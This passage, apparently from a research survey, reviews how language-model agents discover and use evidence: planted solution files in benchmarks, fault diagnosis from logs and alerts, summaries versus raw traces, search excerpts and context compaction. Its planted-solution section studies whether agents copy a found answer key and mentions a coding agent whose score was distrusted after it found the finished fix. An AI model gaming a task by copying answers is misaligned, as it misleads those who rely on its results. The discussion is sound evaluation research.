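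The table shows the rates for a single attempt. The models are gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned on command-line tasks. The last column is the interaction rate divided by the discovery rate.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Interaction once discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
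| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command A, tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | under 1% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | under 1% |
| AppWorld | Command A, tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

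Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. That is clearly true on SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the tuned Command A interacted with the solution in nearly two-thirds of the runs where they discovered it.

Discovery also means different things on different benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, an agent can "discover" the solution by listing the files in a folder and seeing the name `solution.sh`, without opening the file. On AppWorld, the agent has read that a command returns the complete solution, so AppWorld is the better test of whether agents use what they read. AppWorld's discovery rates are high because the prompt tells agents to open the help text before they start.

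Repeated attempts make agents more likely to interact with the solution, but the effect varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of tasks, so it often did so on one attempt but not on another. On AppWorld, ten attempts raised that share only to 5.3%.

Ignoring the solution lowered the success rate. With the solution file in place, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 55.9% of Terminal-Bench runs, compared with 44.5% without it. When told to find and execute the file, the model interacted with it in 95% of runs and succeeded in 81.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the model rarely touched the file, its success rate rose by only one percentage point, from 45.9% to 46.9%.

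The model sometimes failed even when it had the full text of the solution. It succeeded in 76% of runs when the researchers pasted the solution into the Terminal-Bench task prompt, and in 62% when they pasted it into the model's own first reasoning step.

All three models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to the stronger models of late 2026.

### Would using the solution be cheating?

An agent might leave a planted solution alone because using it would be cheating. Ignoring the file is good behavior if the user wants the agent to solve the problem itself rather than copy the answer. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, saw reason to distrust a coding agent's score because the agent had found the finished fix in a project's history.

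Engländer and colleagues also examined whether agents avoid the solution because they suspect a trap. They took the runs in which an agent discovered the solution but didn't interact with it, and used GLM-4.7 to sort them into five categories based on the agent's reasoning and actions in the three turns after each discovery. GLM-4.7 found suspicion of a trap in none of these runs, and the table omits that category.

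| Benchmark | Model | Never mentioned the solution | Mentioned it but made no plan to use it | Preferred its own approach | Planned to use it but did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 50.0% | 44.6% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 75.7% | 19.5% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 98.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
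| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 78.3% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

No category covers concerns about cheating. An agent that wrote that it shouldn't use an answer key would probably fall under "preferred its own approach", which never exceeds 4.9%, so agents seldom gave cheating as a reason. But a model's written reasoning can leave out the real cause of its behavior. GLM-4.7 also judged some of its own runs, although the researchers checked 50 classifications by hand and found that the evidence it quoted was correct.

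The Terminal-Bench prompt is stronger evidence against the cheating explanation. It includes the instruction to "investigate every file you discovered" before starting the task, so the agent was supposed to read `solution.sh`. The agent failed to do so in about half of the runs or more, depending on the model.

The researchers also put the solution in a file called `README.md`, a name that doesn't suggest an answer key. gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same as the 37.1% for `solution.sh`. An agent that hasn't opened the README doesn't know it contains the answer, so it can't be leaving the file alone to avoid cheating. The name `solution.sh` could still attract some agents and deter others, with the two effects cancelling out.

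The 95% interaction rate under direct instructions shows that the model was able to use the file. It doesn't settle the matter, because telling an agent to execute a file also gives it permission to do so.

Cheating therefore probably explains little of the result on Terminal-Bench. It is harder to rule out on AppWorld, where the help text openly offers the solution and nothing in the prompt tells the agent to try every command. Researchers could test this by adding a line to the AppWorld prompt saying that the agent may use anything it finds, without mentioning the solution.

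### From planted solutions to ordinary evidence

Engländer and colleagues argue that if agents ignore a labeled solution, they are unlikely to use the subtler information in real environments. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a planted solution is meant to be unexpected. An agent diagnosing a fault opens logs and tables because it expects them to help, and it may pay more attention to information it was looking for.

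The result applies best to evidence that an agent comes across while looking for something else, such as an incident report in a list of files, or a warning about a second fault in a log that the agent opened to check the first.

The theory of information scent predicts that agents will open a source more often if its title is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b interacted with a file called `SOLUTION.md` in 8.6% of runs. Renaming it `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` lowered the rate slightly, to 7.0%. More informative titles evidently don't always help, though this isn't a full test of the theory because the original name was already a strong cue.

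Ordinary evidence also takes more work to use than a finished script. In one version of the Terminal-Bench test, the researchers encrypted the solution and supplied a separate file explaining how to decrypt it. The interaction rate fell to 19.6%, and the agent succeeded in 37.9% of runs, compared with 44.5% when it had no solution. The experiment doesn't show why, but the agent may have wasted effort on files it couldn't use.

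### Reading the rule and blaming the table

DataTrace includes a more ordinary case. Kwok and colleagues removed the test that enforced a rule on order numbers and let in one duplicate order, which inflated later totals. The root cause was the unenforced rule, not the duplicate.

GPT-4o-mini saw the violation in all 30 of its runs but never named the rule as the cause, blaming tables further downstream instead.

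GPT-5-mini inspected the rule less often but named it in 10 of 30 runs. When it was wrong, it tended to treat the fault as ordinary duplicate data and identify either the table the rule was meant to protect or the raw source table as the source. These wrong answers are closer to the truth than GPT-4o-mini's. Deleting the duplicate would correct the totals, but the database would still accept new duplicates.

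DataTrace's main test, which used models from mid-2026, includes the same kind of fault. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 gave a correct and supported answer every time. The rates were lower for Kimi K3 (67%), Claude Sonnet 5 (50%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash (33%), Grok 4.5 (17%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0%). All of these rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six runs per model. Even so, some newer models can clearly diagnose this fault, while others still can't.

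In the test with ten real incidents, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini likewise read every user's complaint but often named the wrong object. In one incident, a user wanted cards that met three of four criteria, but the query required all four. When the models were wrong, they named the source data or something off the path, never a table downstream of the faulty query.

Kwok and colleagues later collected 40 such incidents and tested newer models on them. GPT-5.6 Sol named the right object in 38 of the 39 runs it completed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 2 of 40, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Language models can therefore use a complaint to identify the right object, but some recent ones still fail to.

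Agents also carried out more steps of an investigation than they justified. On the ten databases with realistic documents, GPT-5 carried out 73% of the reference reasoning steps but justified only 60%, according to a language-model judge. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 65% and 55%.

### Giving the agent every alert

In these DataTrace tests, the agents chose what to open. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) reports 48,000 runs in which the models had much less choice. The runs covered faults in two cloud applications, MicroSS and Online Boutique. Software extracted alerts from the logs, metrics and traces, and each model received all the alerts for a fault at the start.

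The models worked in three ways. In the simplest, the model also received a full map of the system and answered in one pass. In the other two, it could use tools to explore the map, either deciding each step as it went or planning first. In all three, the model gave three ranked guesses at the faulty component and the type of fault.

The researchers tested six models with downloadable weights, ranging in size from Meta's Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) to Cohere's Command R+ (104 billion). Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model from 2025, performed best overall. A guess in the table counts as right only if both the component and the type of fault are correct.

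| Application | Way of working | First guess right | One of three guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSS | One pass | 31% | 36% |
| MicroSS | Step by step | 29% | 35% |
| MicroSS | Plan first | 24% | 30% |
| MicroSS | Random guessing | 2% | 6% |
| Online Boutique | One pass | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Online Boutique | Step by step | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| Online Boutique | Plan first | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Online Boutique | Random guessing | 0.1% | 0.4% |

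Qwen did much better than chance, but it was usually wrong even when given every alert. Exploring the system made little difference. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, showed the same pattern on MicroSS. In 61% of one-pass runs and 78% of plan-first runs, at least one of its three explanations of how the fault had spread followed real connections in the system, but it found the right fault in 29% of runs with each method.

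The trace alerts often seem to have made the models' diagnoses worse. Removing them often improved accuracy, by up to 6 or 7 points for component and fault type together. In contrast, removing the metric alerts typically lowered accuracy at finding the faulty component by 7 to 15 points, and removing the log alerts lowered accuracy on the fault type by up to 13 points. Riddell and colleagues noticed that the models focused on the calls between services shown in the traces and overlooked other connections, such as which machine a service ran on. The trace alerts were also numerous and noisy, so they could obscure rarer but more important signals.

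To find out what went wrong, the researchers drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures and had GPT-5 label 3,073 runs. Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer:

- fixing on one hypothesis too early
- repeating steps without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted

Runs that had one of these failures were correct at least 15 percentage points less often than runs that didn't. This doesn't show that the failures caused the wrong answers, since a difficult fault could produce both. Two of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5's labeled runs and agreed closely.

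The low accuracy also can't all be due to poor reasoning. The software that extracted the alerts may have missed the decisive signal or included false ones, and even a perfect reader might not have identified every fault. The models are also fairly old. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Beyond Fault Localization* usually named the right service, although it was diagnosing a different application and didn't have to name the fault type.

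### Are agents curious?

Engländer and colleagues attribute their results to a lack of "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognize and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue more broadly, in the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026), that current agents explore "stochastically", by sampling from a fixed distribution, rather than curiously. The paper reports no experiments.

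Their argument starts from the fact that a language model's weights are fixed once training ends. A new observation changes the model's input but not the function that turns the input into probabilities for the next token. Developers can make the sampling more random, or generate many answers and keep the best, but neither changes what the model has learned about its environment.

The claim is that agents don't select actions based on what they expect to learn from them. The probability of each action still depends on everything in the context window, and Jia and Li found that an agent's next tool is often predictable.

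Amayuelas and colleagues take their definition of curiosity from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A curious agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions and improves those predictions as it works. It chooses actions it expects to improve them further, and it keeps the improvements after the original observations have left its context window. For open-ended research, it must also choose its own questions.

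Earlier designs rewarded a program for encountering anything it couldn't predict. Such a program could get stuck watching static on a television, which is always unpredictable but teaches it nothing, so later designs rewarded the program for improving its predictions instead.

An agent that is curious in this sense would diagnose a fault by keeping several possible causes in mind and predicting what each log would contain under each cause. It would then open the log most likely to help it distinguish between the causes.

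The main reply Amayuelas and colleagues consider is that a model can learn within its context window. As an agent reads more, its predictions can become more accurate even though its weights stay the same. They accept that this could count as predicting the environment and learning from it. But they answer that the agent still chooses actions to complete its task rather than to improve its predictions, and that it loses what it learned once the observations leave the context window.

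The second part of this answer matters little for a diagnosis that fits in one context window. The first part is the main point of dispute, and it isn't convincing as it stands. Under the value-of-information formula, an agent that aims only to make the right repair already has a reason to open an informative log, so it can investigate well without a separate reward for learning.

The paper also doesn't show that agents fail to choose informative actions. It cites the planted-solution experiment as evidence that tool-using agents don't measurably improve their predictions, but that experiment measured whether agents interacted with a solution, not how well they predicted. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, an untested system's curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which doesn't show that the system isn't curious. Most agents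 built on language models seem to be in this category.

They do propose testing this by offering an agent two actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one. For a diagnosing agent, a researcher could provide two logs that take the same effort to read, only one of which can distinguish between the remaining possible causes. The logs' names shouldn't reveal which one it is, but the agent should be able to work it out from what it has already read.

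## Do agents decide better with the full record than with a summary?

Researchers can measure how much worse an agent decides without the full record by giving the same agent different views of the same events, such as a score, a written summary or the original traces, and comparing what it does.

### Scores, summaries or traces

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, made this comparison with an agent that improves the scaffold, or surrounding program, of another model. The agent was Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, had to identify a disease from symptoms, criminal charges from the facts of a case, and the starting materials of a chemical reaction from its product. The researchers kept this classifier's weights fixed, so the agent could raise its accuracy only by improving the scaffold, which decided which labeled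 examples the classifier stored and which it saw with each new text.

The agent wrote two scaffolds in each of 20 rounds. After each round, software ran the new scaffolds on a set of practice problems and saved their code, their accuracy and the traces of their runs. The traces included the prompts, the classifier's replies and the changes to its memory.

In all three versions of the experiment, the agent could read the code and scores of earlier scaffolds. One version gave it nothing else, another added a language model's summaries, and the full system gave it the raw traces. The table also includes a control in which the agent made independent attempts from the same starting point.

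| What the agent could learn from earlier attempts | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Adding summaries to the scores raised the median scaffold's result by only 0.3 points, and the best scaffold did slightly worse than the best one produced with scores alone. Neither version did clearly better than the control, so the agent seems to have learned almost nothing useful from scores or summaries. When the agent had traces, its median scaffold beat the best one from any other version.

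These accuracies could overstate the gain because they come from the practice problems, whose results guided the agent's changes. But on new problems, the scaffold that Lee and colleagues selected from the version with traces still reached 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by people.

The traces were too long for the agent to read in full. In the largest setting that Lee and colleagues studied, testing one scaffold could produce 10 million tokens of records. The agent searched the files with `grep`, which finds lines containing a given piece of text, and printed selected files with `cat`. In a separate run, the agent improved a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2, a newer version of the command-line benchmark. Lee and colleagues found that it read a median of 82 files per round in that run. About 40% of the files were traces, 41% were code, and only 6% were scores or summaries.

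The experiment therefore compared two ways of selecting from the record. The summarizer chose what to include in advance, while an agent with the traces could form a suspicion and then search them for evidence.

The Terminal-Bench 2 run illustrates the advantage of the full record. The agent's first two scaffolds fixed different bugs, but both also added instructions for the model to clean up before finishing. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%, compared with 64.4% for the scaffold the agent started from. The agent concluded that the cleanup instructions had lowered the scores by leading the model to delete things it still needed. It restored the original prompt but kept the bug fixes, and the resulting scaffold scored 63.3%. An agent that saw only a summary of either attempt could easily have blamed the bug fix. But this is a single run, and nobody repeated it with summaries to see whether the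 agent would reach the same conclusion.

Based on their experience, Lee and colleagues advise developers to store logs in a regular format with consistent file names so that simple text searches work well. Information foraging theory would suggest the same.

The main comparison covers only one kind of task and one agent. The 40 scaffolds in each version are not independent tests, because the agent could build later ones on a lucky early discovery. A more careful summarizer might have kept the details that mattered. No version gave the agent both summaries and traces, so the experiment can't show whether summaries would have helped it find what it needed in the traces. A lower best score alongside a slightly higher median is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' suggestion that summaries may do harm.

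### What the better scaffolds changed

A better scaffold can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or let it solve problems it could not solve before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call the first effect elicitation and the second expansion. They used Lee and colleagues' method to improve several scaffolds, then ran the old and new versions many times on each task.

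Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It uses the same formula as interaction@k in the planted-solution experiment, except that c is the number of successes. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 of 64 attempts with the old scaffold and in 40 of 64 with the new one. Its pass@1 rises from 8% to 63%, but its pass@64 is 100% with both scaffolds. A gain that shrinks as k grows therefore comes mostly from elicitation, meaning that the new scaffold helps the model use an ability it already had.

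When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, predicted criminal charges, the new scaffold raised its pass@1 by 25.1 percentage points but its pass@64 by only 3. With the old scaffold, the model solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. With the new one, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. Those 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained in pass@1.

On a single attempt, gpt-oss-20b with the new scaffold also beat the larger gpt-oss-120b with the old one by 16 points. The larger model had caught up by the eleventh attempt, and after 64 attempts it led by 60% to 56%.

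The new scaffold could help more when it changed which evidence the model received. One of HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold followed its first search with a query that restated the question, and it never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. The new scaffold used the first result to write a more specific second query. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, answered correctly in 122.

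Such cases did little to increase the share of the hardest HotpotQA questions that the model could solve. After 128 attempts, the model had solved 71% of them with the old scaffold and 71% to 73% with the new ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78% with the old scaffold.

The 15-point gap between summaries and traces in Lee and colleagues' experiment may therefore come largely from the classifier answering more reliably the problems it could already solve. Kim and colleagues always gave the improving agent access to traces, so their experiment doesn't show how much of any gain depended on reading them.

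### What a final answer leaves out

Other researchers have compared different views of a single run. In Kim and Lee's (2026) *BTS-AgentBench*, agents from the GPT, Gemini and Opus families answered questions about sensor data from buildings and heating systems. Over several steps in each conversation, the user may leave out a time that the agent has to ask for, change the request, and then ask whether the data are good enough to report.

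In one task, the agent had to rank sensors for March, rank them again for February, and then check the quality of the February winner's data. A GPT model ranked both months but then checked the March winner's data. Its final answer still passed because the test of that answer didn't depend on which sensor the model had used. A reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the February ranking with the sensor named in the next tool call.

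Kim and Lee examined 216 failed runs and found that 123 of them had passed the check on the final answer. In only 14 runs did the final answer reveal everything that had gone wrong. In the other 202, the tool calls or earlier turns revealed additional failures. (Their results by model add up to 222 failures, but a difference of six wouldn't change the conclusion.)

They also looked for basic facts about the investigation in three views of each run, including successful ones.

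| Fact | Times the agent used it | Found in final answer | Found in all the agent's replies | Found in tool records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor whose data quality it checked | 1,103 | 106 | 402 | 1,103 |
| Start and end of the period it checked | 1,103 | 0 | 0 | 1,103 |
| Value it looked up | 774 | 391 | 488 | 774 |
| Time of that value | 774 | 23 | 76 | 774 |

These counts exaggerate how much the shorter views leave out. Kim and Lee searched for exact text, so they counted a sensor as missing if a reply gave its room and type but not its code. A date in a different format would also count as missing.

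The count of 14 complete diagnoses out of 216 also needs careful interpretation. The benchmark fails a run for mistakes in its tool calls and intermediate steps, and many of these failures don't show in the final answer. Two human reviewers read a sample that included 31 failed runs, without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. Both judged the content of the answers acceptable in 30 of the 31. Many runs evidently failed because of missed or mishandled steps, even though their answers looked fine.

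A user who wants only a plausible answer may not care about those steps, but an agent that has to repair or repeat the work needs to know about them. The study shows what information each view contains but not how well an agent would use it, because no agent had to diagnose the failed runs.

### Giving a diagnosing model the internal records

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, did ask a model to diagnose runs from different views. The runs came from a small team of agents. Three agents held reports, an aggregator combined the reports into a decision, and a submitter turned the decision into an action. Han broke one of four rules at a time:

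- Routing: a report that the aggregator needs doesn't reach it.
- Admission: the team accepts an unverified report or counts copies of one report as independent.
- State: the team loses or overwrites information that it had accepted.
- Action: the submitter encodes a correct decision in a form that the system rejects.

To isolate each fault, Han replayed a run up to the step in question and continued it with the rule intact or broken. Han ran 72 test problems in each of four software frameworks, which gave 288 broken runs. The agents on the team and the diagnosing model all used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

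The diagnosing model first saw only the public output: what the agents said and the action they took. It identified the broken rule in 76 of the 288 runs (26.4%). Han then added the internal records, including what each agent had received, which reports the team had accepted and how the team's shared information had changed. With these, the model identified the rule in 182 runs (63.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 27 to 47 percentage points.

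Most of the improvement came from catching routing failures. The public output revealed almost nothing except failed actions, which are visible because the system rejects them. With the internal records, which list what the aggregator received, the model caught every routing failure. It still missed most admission and state failures, even though the records contained the evidence for them.

An admission failure can be invisible from outside because the team may still reach the right answer. In one run, two independent reports with a weight of 2 each supported the answer BETA. Two reports with a weight of 3 each supported DELTA, but they were copies of the same news story and should have counted once, so BETA should have won 4 to 3. The admission step counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead 6 to 4. The aggregator noticed the duplication itself and answered BETA, so the public transcript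 could have been the same if the admission step had worked.

The team answered correctly in 43 of the 72 runs with a broken admission rule. The number rose to 58 when Han let the agents write longer outputs, so that none ran out of space. An agent that investigates only after a wrong answer would never look into the runs with correct answers.

### Knowing that a record is incomplete

A diagnosing agent also needs to recognize when its evidence can't settle the question. Han makes this precise. Let E be the records available and W(E) the set of all possible runs that could have produced them. The verdict is:

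- "supported" if every run in W(E) breaks the rule
- "ruled out" if no run in W(E) breaks it
- "unknown" if some do and some don't

Removing records leaves fewer facts for a possible run to match, so the set of matching runs stays the same or grows. If W(E) is the set of possible runs that match the records E, and E′ is what remains of E, then W(E) ⊆ W(E′). A verdict that holds for every run in W(E′) therefore also holds for every run in W(E). This means losing records can turn a definite verdict into "unknown", but cannot turn "supported" into "ruled out" or the reverse.

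The model didn't follow this logic when its prompt only described the four rules. After Han removed the decisive records, it still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases (75%). It also reversed its verdict in 138 of 1,152 comparisons between a larger and a smaller set of records. Removing irrelevant records changed its verdict in 125 of 384 cases.

Agents that work from summaries don't necessarily become less confident when a detail is missing. In Han's tests, the model usually filled the gap with a definite answer.

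Han tried to correct this by stating in the prompt what evidence each verdict requires. Unjustified verdicts fell to 53 of 533 cases, and to 8 of 435 when the prompt also included worked examples. These figures exclude unfinished responses, and the model completed only 78% of its answers without the examples and 67% with them. By the standard Han had set in advance, the result is therefore inconclusive.

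The improvement also didn't fully carry over to Co-STORM, a system built by other developers. The model with the stricter prompt still answered "unknown" in all 28 Co-STORM cases where the decisive record was missing. But when Han removed only irrelevant records, the model kept its verdict in 13 of 28 cases, compared with all 287 usable cases in the original benchmark.

### Previews and whole pages in web search

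Search agents regularly choose between a preview and a full page. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of letting an agent open the page. The benchmark, which the Sieve experiment also used, has 830 questions and documents that average more than 5,000 words. In the standard setting, each search returns the first 512 tokens of five documents. In the alternative setting, the agent also has a tool for reading a whole document.

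| Model | Accuracy with previews only | Accuracy with whole documents available | Documents opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 43.6% | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 11.7% | 0.27 |

With a tool for reading the original documents, GPT-4.1 answered about 68 more questions correctly, although it opened fewer than two documents per question. Some of this gain may have come from extra searching, because the model also searched 10.0 times per question instead of 8.7. Qwen3-32B gained little, but it opened a document only about once in every four questions, too rarely for the tool to help much.

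For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appeared within the first 512 tokens of at least one document, so a preview could include it. But the agent first had to find that document, and the questions combine several clues, some of which may appear further down or on another page.

Finding the right documents was a bigger problem than reading them. When Chen and colleagues gave the models all the documents marked as evidence for each question, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. Both models date from 2025, and stronger models now come close to solving the benchmark, so the 8-point gain from opening documents may not apply to them.

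### Choosing the excerpt to fit the query

Previews that show the opening of a document have an obvious weakness, since the opening is the same whatever the agent is looking for. *CORE*, a search scaffold from November 2026, selects an excerpt for each query instead. It first retrieves 300 passages of up to 1,024 tokens each. A second model compares every token in the query with every token in each passage and selects up to ten passages. From each of these, the system returns only the stretch that best matches the query, usually about a tenth of the passage. It scores each stretch as follows:

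score = Σ_i max_j s_ij

Here s_ij is the similarity between token i of the query and token j of the stretch. The formula takes each query token's highest similarity to any token in the stretch and adds these up. A stretch scores well if it has something close to every part of the query, even if the wording differs.

The researchers compared their system with the scaffolds of Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenResearcher. All three searched the same passages. The Tongyi scaffold shows the opening of each passage, while OpenResearcher shows a very short excerpt chosen to fit the query. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, with the average number of tokens returned per search in brackets.

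| Agent's model | Tongyi scaffold | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% (26,316) | 91.4% (3,690) | 94.9% (3,365) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% (20,757) | 80.7% (3,022) | 87.1% (3,701) |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 65.7% (15,259) | 79.9% (1,447) | 80.1% (1,713) |

The scaffold with by far the longest search results had the lowest accuracy with every model. But length alone doesn't explain CORE's lead, because its results weren't always the shortest. CORE also had the highest accuracy with all three models on two larger collections. On those collections, the Tongyi scaffold beat OpenResearcher only once, with Qwen3.8-27B on a set of just 57 questions.

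The scaffolds also differ in how an agent reads a document after finding it, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the excerpts. A test of the system's parts comes closer to doing so. With the Tongyi model, accuracy was 4.6% without search, 62.6% with whole passages and 70.8% with selected excerpts. But the selected excerpts came with a better ranking of the passages, so some of the 8-point improvement may come from finding better passages rather than showing less of them. In the snippet-removal experiment with Sieve, short excerpts matched to the query also improved accuracy.

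Accuracy rose by another 9 points, to 80.1%, when the agent could also expand an excerpt. To do this, the agent names a document and the information it needs, and the system returns the most relevant passage and a neighboring one in their original wording. The same change stopped the system from repeating excerpts the agent had already received, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

One run with GPT-5.4 shows why an agent may need to expand an excerpt. The agent had to name the room that an author, in the introduction to a bestseller, had credited with making them start the book. It identified the author as Betty Friedan and found an excerpt from a history of the New York Public Library. The excerpt quoted Friedan as saying that she wouldn't have started the book without the library, which was enough to show the agent where to look, but it broke off before naming the room. The agent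 opened the surrounding text and found the rest of the sentence, which named the Frederick Lewis Allen Room.

### Overviews that suit any incident

Some useful summaries don't depend on the particular problem. In *SLS-BENCH*, Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl (2026) asked agents to write incident reports from logs averaging 56,000 lines. The logs are synthetic, but the researchers based each of the 90 incidents on a real company's published account. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning, which was among the best models, scored 0.73 out of 1. It took about seven minutes and cost $1.56 per incident.

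The researchers examined ten of the agent's runs and found that it always started in much the same way, by checking the log's format and size, the period it covered, the machines and services involved, and how the number of errors changed over time. Of the 361 results it received from its tools, 75 (21%) contained general information of this kind, which software could have calculated before the agent started. Iakovlev and colleagues propose giving the agent this overview at the beginning, but they haven't tested how much time or money it would save.

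In Lee and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 2 run, an agent with access to thousands of pages of raw traces concluded that the model using its scaffold would benefit from a summary. Its most successful change was to begin each task with a short description of the computer, including its files, installed programming languages and available memory, which agents typically spend their first two to four turns finding out. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks, compared with 74.7% for the one it was based on. That is a difference of only one or two tasks, and the agent had used the same tasks to develop the scaffold.

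An overview can replace these early steps because every investigation begins with the same questions, but it is much less likely to contain the lines that explain a particular failure. GPT-5.4 usually reconstructed the main course of an incident well but was weaker at supporting its account with evidence from the log. In its worst-supported reports, the main errors were leaving out or misreading critical evidence, which a list of services and error counts wouldn't correct.

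### When a short view is enough

An agent can decide correctly from a few records if someone has selected them for the question at hand. In another of Han's tests, the diagnosing model received only the records needed to judge a particular rule. It identified all 192 violations and raised no false alarms in 192 cases without one. With the full internal records, the same model had identified only 63% of the broken rules. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the smaller sets also included the rule itself and a statement of which logs were complete, and some of the cases were different. But they suggest that the model's main difficulty was finding the decisive entry among the others.

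In that test, Han chose the records with software that had advance information about which ones mattered, which a working agent lacks. The agent can search only with a query that it or its scaffold has written, and the excerpt it gets will fit that query even if the query is wrong. In the *Blow Out* example, the old scaffold kept searching with the original question, so better excerpts from the same articles wouldn't have led it to the producer.

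The agent therefore needs to be able to return to the original when an excerpt is incomplete or its first theory fails. A summary can easily include a link to the log, which the agent has to read only when needed. The link protects against a bad summary only if the agent detects that something is missing and then opens the source. In Han's tests, the model usually gave a definite verdict even when the decisive record was missing, and Qwen3-32B rarely opened a document even when it had a tool to do so.

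## What happens when agents work from summaries of their own past?

An agent on a long job also produces a full record of its own work, and at some point it usually has to continue from a shortened version. Each turn adds the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's output, and the model rereads the whole history before it acts. A long history can exceed the context window, but rereading it becomes expensive well before that. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that rereading earlier text accounted for 78% of the cost of running GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.

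In preliminary tests in *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. Agents may need little of this output. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a line of output as used if the agent later refers to a value in it, such as a number or a file path. By this measure, agents never used 36% of their tool outputs, and they used only 29% of the tokens in the files they read. But the measure misses some useful lines, such as a log entry that leads the agent to drop a theory without referring to the entry.

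Most sessions don't get long enough for compaction, which *TraceLab* (2026) found in 4.5% of Claude sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions. But sessions with compaction accounted for 44.2% of all tokens in a record of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions cited by Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Token Savings*. The median compaction removed 72.8% of the agent's context.

### Dropping old outputs or summarizing them

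In 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two main methods in SWE-agent. The first keeps all the agent's reasoning and tool calls but replaces every output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder.

In the second method, once 31 turns have built up, a model summarizes the oldest 21 and leaves the last ten unchanged. After another 21 turns, the model updates the summary to include the 21 oldest turns not yet summarized.

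The table shows the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems that each agent solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | Full history | Old outputs dropped | Old turns summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
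| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Dropping outputs cut the cost by more than half in four of the five configurations. Summaries were more elaborate but did no better overall. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking solved significantly fewer problems with either method, and its score fell 9 points with summaries.

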